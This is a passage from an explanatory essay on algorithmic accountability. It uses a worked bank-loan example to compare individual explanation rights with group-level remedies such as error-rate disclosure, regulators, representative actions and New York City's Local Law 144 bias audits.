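All 950 letters are true. An applicant in group B who reads that her debts were too high can check that this is right, but she can't learn from the letter that the bank approved 60% of group A and 45% of her own group. To find that out, someone has to collect the decisions and count them by group. If the woman in the loan case belongs to group B and gets her loan after correcting her record, the bank will have approved 451 people in her group instead of 450.

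The gap doesn't prove that anyone has wronged group B, because quite different circumstances could produce the same figures:

- People in group B earn less, owe more and default more often. Society may have treated them unfairly, but the bank has a reason to refuse many of them.
- They owe more but repay just as reliably, so the model's weight on debt is too heavy for them.
- A lender that mostly serves group B reports its customers' debts twice. The letters correctly describe what the model did with the false figures.

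If the weight is too heavy or the records are false, group B has a strong complaint. If its members really do default more often, people will disagree about whether the bank owes them anything, and more data won't settle that. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a gap in outcomes alone doesn't distinguish unjustified bias from the influence of legitimate factors. In small groups, the gap may also be due to chance. With 20 applicants in each group, the same percentages would mean 12 approvals and 9, a difference of three people.

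### The burden on the individual

A right to explanation relies on the people affected to notice that something is wrong. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, compare this with online consent, where people click "agree" on privacy policies they haven't read and couldn't negotiate. They fear that explanations will create a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people have too little time, money and expertise to use them. They also point out that methods for explaining a complex model simplify it and tend to leave out unusual cases. People with unusual cases may be the most likely to ask for an explanation, though Edwards and Veale knew of no research on this.

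One of their examples concerns Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts suggesting an arrest record. To rely on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, she would have to show that a decision had significantly affected her, but she had only seen an advert she could ignore. The harm is much easier to recognise across thousands of searches than in a single one.

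Someone with time and expertise may still be unable to change anything. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of transparency, one of which is that it can be disconnected from power. If a corrupt practice continues after everyone knows about it, knowing may only make people more cynical. An organisation can also hide what matters by disclosing too much, for example by printing hundreds of reams of records. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying how a system connects people and organisations instead of focusing on what is inside it. In the example, the bank could publish its model's entire code and group B would still have no say over how heavily the model weighs debt.

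These criticisms are convincing against anyone who offers explanation as the only remedy, but weaker against someone who wants it as one remedy among several. Edwards and Veale themselves look for other remedies in the same regulation.

### When one person's evidence starts a collective case

Defenders of individual rights can reply that collective cases often start with one person who asks a question. A good test of this reply is the case against iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first case about algorithmic hiring bias to end in a settlement with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the commission, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected woman applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and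 the company offered her an interview. The commission alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified people because of their age. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants.

This supports the reply, since one person's evidence helped many others get money. But she got the evidence by testing the software herself, and one test was enough only because the rule was so crude. If a woman in group B reapplied as a member of group A with the same debts and income, the bank would refuse her again, because its model doesn't use group membership.

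Pooling explanations wouldn't necessarily help either. If all 550 people the bank refused in group B acted together, as the French drivers did against Uber, they would have 550 true letters about debt and income, but they still wouldn't know how many people the bank had approved in either group.

An inspector with access to everyone's explanations could also run a test Ferrara describes, in which a second model predicts people's group from the explanations alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. For example, a hiring model might favour women on one factor and penalise them on another, so that the effects cancel out in the totals. As with the gap in approvals, someone would still have to argue that the difference in treatment was unjust.

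### Public scrutiny

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks who gains power when a government explains its algorithms. A counterfactual explanation lets a person get what she wants, but on the state's terms. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, perhaps by moving to another home or getting mental health treatment. With so much at stake, the parents would have to obey advice they couldn't question.

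Full technical transparency avoids this but makes the public dependent on experts who can interpret the information. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so they hire experts, who may come from the companies that built the systems. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about the tool it uses to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. It shared data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families, and Pamuk argues that the county has never publicly justified the value judgements behind the tool.

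Pamuk proposes instead that officials justify the system as a whole. They would have to explain why they set it up, what they designed it to optimise, how they weighed one kind of error against another, and who gains and loses. They would defend these choices in legislatures, public hearings and the press. The public would decide what counts as fair, and could ask more than whether the officials had followed existing law.

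The British exam grades of 2020 are Pamuk's best evidence. Almost 40% of pupils got lower grades than they expected. The government explained which kinds of school had lost out and how trying to prevent grade inflation had led to this. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm was legal, so a court might have found nothing wrong with it.

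But this was an unusually favourable case. Pupils across the country received their grades at the same time and could compare them, and many had parents who vote. Pamuk also discusses a 2025 American policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for grounds to revoke their visas. Those students can't vote in American elections, and a majority of voters might accept a justification that the students had good reason to reject. Pamuk acknowledges that the approach needs an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, likewise conclude that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience.

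Pamuk is writing about governments. A private bank's customers can't vote out its directors, so they need someone else to demand the figures for them.

### Secrecy as a choice

Companies often refuse to disclose more about their models on the grounds that competitors could copy them or applicants could game them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues against taking these reasons at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own, as when an estate agent prefers a quick sale to a high price. The paper treats public bodies, and some private decision-makers, as agents of the public. Outsiders can't tell whether such an agent has chosen secrecy to protect a good model or to hide a bad one.

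They propose starting with information that gives away neither the model nor how to game it, namely how often it makes each kind of error in each group. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut. Suppose that the bank's figures look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay a loan | 650 | 600 |
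| Those among them whom the bank refuses | 90 (14%) | 180 (30%) |
| People whom the bank approves | 600 | 450 |
| Those among them who default | 40 (6.7%) | 30 (6.7%) |

The bank loses money on the same share of loans in both groups, so nothing in its accounts suggests a problem. Yet it turns away reliable borrowers in group B at about twice the rate of those in the other group. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the bank would have to explain why, and might have to reveal more about its training data and design. It could, for example, disclose technical details to a regulator and error rates to the public.

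In practice, the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this from how they repaid other lenders, or by lending to a small random sample of them, but that costs money. A bank might also deny that it is the public's agent, since it works for its shareholders. The error rates that a company reports about itself can be self-serving, just as secrecy can, so somebody independent has to check them.

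### Regulators, impact assessments and representative actions

A data protection authority can demand the bank's records without waiting for a complaint and examine all 2,000 applications together. But it may be unable to compare the groups if the bank never recorded each applicant's group.

Impact assessments, which Edwards and Veale recommend, take place before anyone has been refused. The GDPR requires a controller to assess high-risk processing in advance, including its necessity, its risks and the measures planned against them. A careful bank might discover at this stage that one lender reports debts twice. But the controller writes the assessment itself, must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate", and doesn't have to publish it. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organisations, including many that use credit scoring systems, to identify the groups their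 systems could harm and to notify an authority. Legislators have postponed this part of the Act to December 2027.

In a representative action, an organisation sues for many people at once. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to let approved organisations seek court orders and compensation for consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. In 2022, in a case between the German consumer federation vzbv and Facebook's parent company, the CJEU held that national law may let such an organisation sue without instructions from any particular user. The members of Group B would then not need spare time or expertise. But the organisation would have to prove that the bank had broken a law, and unequal approval rates are not illegal in themselves. It would also need figures that only the bank has, which it might not get unless a court ordered the bank to disclose them or a law required their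 publication.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If groups A and B were job applicants, the ratio for group B would be

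$$\frac{450/1000}{600/1000} = 0.75$$

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure harms a group, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. An audit would therefore provide evidence of group harm that none of the 950 letters could provide.

Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or doesn't have to follow it.

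Employers may also have good reason not to publish an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that the researchers thought lawyers might consider a missing audit less risky than a published one that showed bias. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Many of the other results are hard to trust, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the two-group example another 200 people applied and nobody knows their group. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 450 ÷ 1,200, or 37.5%.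 If it selected them all, the rate would be 650 ÷ 1,200, or about 54%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90, so the audit could not show whether it was below the 0.8 threshold.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

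An audit can miss a problem even when its data are complete. For tools that score candidates, auditors report how many people in each group score above the median. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, two groups could do equally well by this measure while one gets nearly all the interviews. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Some audits used invented applicants with random scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules largely let auditors decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors are required to compare results only by race and sex, so they would not have to report that a tool rejects everyone over 60.

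The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by a technology vendor. The department relied on complaints to find violations and had received only two in two years. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts the bias audits that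 the law requires of employers, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

Better enforcement would produce more audits but wouldn't change what happens after a bad one. An employer that reports a ratio of 0.75 has complied with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool. The law doesn't require it to reconsider anyone it rejected or to justify the gap, though Cofone and Strandburg would require a justification. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law, but they could use a published audit as evidence in a discrimination case.

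Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers have responded by giving up the tools. Their applicants may or may not be better off. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among their human recruiters, so nobody has to calculate an impact ratio for those recruiters' decisions.
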